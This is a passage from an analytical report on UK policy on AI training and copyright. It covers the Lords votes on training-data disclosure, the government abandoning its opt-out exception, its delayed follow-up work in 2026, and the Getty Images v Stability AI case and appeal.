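The consultation closed in February 2025, before ping-pong began, and only about 3 per cent of respondents supported the opt-out. Officials took months to analyse the replies, but ministers could tell what musicians and publishers thought without a full count. In the statement published as UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), Kendall gave the creative industries' opposition as her reason and did not mention the votes in the Lords. This omission proves little, because ministers rarely credit the people who defeated them, but the consultation responses would have been much the same if Kidron had never tabled an amendment.

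Few of the companies the opt-out was meant to attract supported it, either. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a broader exception, and ministers had little reason to keep defending a compromise that most people on both sides disliked.

The artists' campaign is harder to separate from the votes. The silent album and the newspaper covers attacked the opt-out directly, and both appeared before ping-pong. But the Lords votes gave campaigners repeated opportunities for publicity. Artists sent their letter to the Prime Minister just before the vote of 12 May, and every later round gave newspapers a new defeat to report. The campaign in turn made it easier for peers to vote against the government.

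Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. She had not put her name to the opt-out, so she could drop it without contradicting herself. This probably made the announcement easier, but Kyle had already made the important concession.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March, twelve days before the government's deadline. Its members included Viscount Colville, who had supported Kidron in January 2025, and Lord Knight, who had voted for 49D and later returned to the government's side. The committee told ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and adopt a "licensing-first" approach, in which developers normally pay for the works they use. It also wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training data in more detail than the EU's summaries do, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright*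 (2026).

DLA Piper noted that developers could have made some of that disclosure confidentially, to a regulator. This would answer the objection about trade secrets better than anything in Kidron's amendments, because a regulator could examine a full list without showing it to a developer's rivals. But copyright owners would not see the list either, and would depend on the regulator to tell them what it found.

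The committee's report probably came too late to change the decision on the opt-out. On 11 March, five days after the committee published it, Bambridge (2026) reported for Politico, in *UK to rule out sweeping AI copyright overhaul*, that ministers would not take the opt-out forward, citing three people briefed on the government's thinking. A government does not usually write a 150-page report in five days, though ministers may have learned the committee's views earlier, during its inquiry. They accepted its advice on the opt-out, where they had already changed position, but did not adopt its proposal for a disclosure law.

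Unsettled court cases in Britain and America gave the government a reason not to choose a replacement for option 3, the opt-out, but they were not a particular reason to reject the opt-out itself.

### What would have happened without the amendments?

The closest comparison is the Conservatives' own broad exception, which they abandoned without a Lords amendment to force them. Labour's proposal was milder but met at least as much opposition. Ministers would therefore probably have dropped or heavily rewritten the opt-out even if the peers had not amended the Data Bill.

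Without the peers, ministers might have taken much longer to drop their preference for the opt-out. Ping-pong meant Kyle had to answer for it in May 2025, and the reporting duty meant Kendall had to publish a position by 18 March 2026. Otherwise, the government could have kept option 3 as its stated preference while it worked on better opt-out tools, and creators would have had to keep campaigning against a proposal that ministers were neither pursuing nor withdrawing.

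The votes also gave ministers reason to expect defeat in the Lords if they proposed an opt-out exception. The exception would have needed legislation, and the government had just lost four votes in a row there, each by more than 100. Those votes were about disclosure, but few of the peers who supported Kidron would have been likely to vote for the exception. The prospect of defeat may have been the peers' strongest influence on the policy, though it is also the hardest to prove, because ministers had no need to mention it.

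The peers probably brought forward the government's public retreat. The government might have dropped the opt-out even without them, but the evidence that could settle this, such as officials' advice to ministers, is not public.

### What happened to the work promised in March 2026?

The government answered the Lords committee in May 2026. Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* reports that it largely repeated its existing positions, which were that it had no preferred option and would keep licensing and transparency under review without intervening yet. Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, said she was pleased that ministers had confirmed they no longer preferred the opt-out, which she called unworkable and unfair to individual owners. She also told the government, in the Communications and Digital Committee's notice *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright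 report* (2026), that it now had to create the right conditions for a licensing market.

That left the four pieces of work Kendall had announced. By mid-October, the government had missed its date for the consultation on digital replicas and had shown little public progress on the other three.

| Work promised on 18 March 2026 | Original date | Position by 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Not launched |
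| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | MPs were asking what progress ministers had made in setting it up |
| Review of creators' control over their work, including input transparency | None | Not published |
| Working group on independent creators | None | In August, ministers said they were setting it up |

The first two had seemed on course on 22 May, when Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in Kendall's department, told Parliament that the consultation would open in the summer and the taskforce would report in the autumn, according to Parallel Parliament. Even if the taskforce had reported on time, its work might not have led to a law. In *AI and copyright*, UK Music complained that the taskforce seemed to be aiming for best practice, while the music industry wanted a legal requirement to label wholly AI-generated content.

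Neither of them concerned the peers' demand. Only the review of creators' control covered input transparency, and the government gave its fullest statement of what it was doing about it in response to a petition by Phelan, a member of the public. *Protect creators' rights*, which opened on Parliament's website in April, asked for a statutory duty on developers to disclose the works they had used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own, which was close to what 49D would have required. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which entitled it to a government response, although it would have needed 100,000 for MPs to consider a debate.

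Ministers replied on 27 August that they were "considering what role greater transparency could play". They were asking what information copyright owners would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and were consulting groups including technical experts and standards bodies. They said this work would inform whether the government had any role, and would include considering a statutory duty like the one in the petition, which would have to be workable and proportionate.

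The mention of a statutory duty was mildly encouraging for its supporters, but ministers had previously been much firmer. In December 2024 they called greater transparency a prerequisite for their preferred policy. On 22 May 2025 Kyle called it "essential and immutable" and promised to propose legislation as soon as he could. Fifteen months later the government was still asking what purpose transparency might serve, although the two Houses had debated that question for half a year and a working group had met to discuss it.

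Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and the government reorganised its departments. In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, Keeley (2026) appealed to his liking for bands such as Oasis and the Smiths and asked him to act on her committee's report. She wrote that unlicensed AI training was making it harder for musicians to earn a living, and that AI-generated material was replacing some of their paid work.

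The reorganisation made it unclear who was responsible for AI and copyright. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade responded to the petition, while digital policy had joined culture in another department. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and digital policy, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked who was now responsible for the subject. The culture department had said it would work with others on it, but she could not tell which minister was leading.

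Dinenage then went through the March promises, asking when the consultation on replicas would open, whether the government still expected an interim report on labelling that autumn, and when it would publish the review covering input transparency. She also asked how ministers were supporting collective licences for smaller creators and representing creators' interests in the government's AI strategy. Another question was which department was running the working groups, which she had complained in June 2025 were being used by ministers to distract Parliament. She set a deadline of 30 October 2026 for the answers.

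These delays broke no law, because the duty in the Act had ended in March.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Without a disclosure law, copyright owners still have to rely on the courts. Getty Images had more money and better evidence than most of them, and its case against Stability AI shows what an owner with those advantages can achieve in court.

Getty claimed that Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. In 2023 Stability asked the High Court to throw out the training claim, arguing that nothing relevant had happened in the UK. The judge found strong support for Stability's account but let the claim continue, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The evidence had gaps and inconsistencies, some of Stability's staff worked in Britain, and she thought disclosure, when each side must hand over relevant documents, might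 lead to a different conclusion.

Getty pursued the claim against Stability AI through disclosure and the cross-examination of witnesses, then gave it up in closing submissions. In a letter of 20 June 2025, the day after the Data Bill became law, Getty attributed this to the effect of the oral evidence. *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court's December ruling on the final orders, describes the abandoned claims as having reached closing submissions "at vast expense". The judge dismissed them and had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

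English judges have still not decided in Getty's case whether training a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed works infringes copyright, because Getty could not show that the copying had happened in Britain. The Earl of Devon had expected an authoritative ruling on this by the summer of 2025.

Getty kept a second claim, which did not depend on where the training took place. Under the 1988 Act, a person who imports or distributes an "infringing copy" can be liable if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. The rule was written for goods such as pirated books. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. According to Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap*, this argument would have let other copyright owners sue AI companies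 operating in Britain wherever they had trained their models.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on this on 4 November 2025. According to the case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, she agreed with Getty that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, and that downloading a model could count as importing it. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never contained copies of Getty's photographs. Training had adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, without storing the pictures in them. Getty won only a very limited trade mark claim.

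Pinsent Masons concluded that a developer could avoid UK copyright by copying works abroad, as long as the finished model did not store or reproduce them. Clause 135 of the peers' January 2025 text would have closed that gap.

Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that after the judgment, Getty called on governments, including the UK's, to set stronger transparency rules. The case only partly supports this request, because Getty already knew that Stability had used its photographs. A duty to disclose where training took place could have saved it years of litigation over a claim it could not prove. Disclosing which works were used would be more useful to a novelist who suspects that a company has used her book but has no evidence and cannot afford a trial to find out.

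In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the appeal had a real prospect of success, that reasonable lawyers could differ on the question, and that no court had considered it before. She also noted that Stability had retired every version of the models covered by her orders.

The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. The main question, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so it needed the judges to rule that a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it.

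If Getty wins, copyright owners will gain some of what clause 135 would have given them, and developers who trained abroad will have a reason to buy licences before they distribute a model in Britain. The gain might be limited to models that people download, because a chatbot that runs on a server in the United States may not count as entering the country under the 1988 Act. If Getty loses, ministers will have to decide whether to change the law on foreign training, which they said in March 2026 they would leave alone for now.

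Neither result will settle everything, as Pinsent Masons explains in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton (2026) expected the appeal to focus on what "infringing copy" means, which leaves open whether training in Britain is lawful. A win for Getty would also make disclosure more useful. The novelist could then have a claim against an American developer that distributed its model in Britain, but she would still have to prove the company had trained it on her book.
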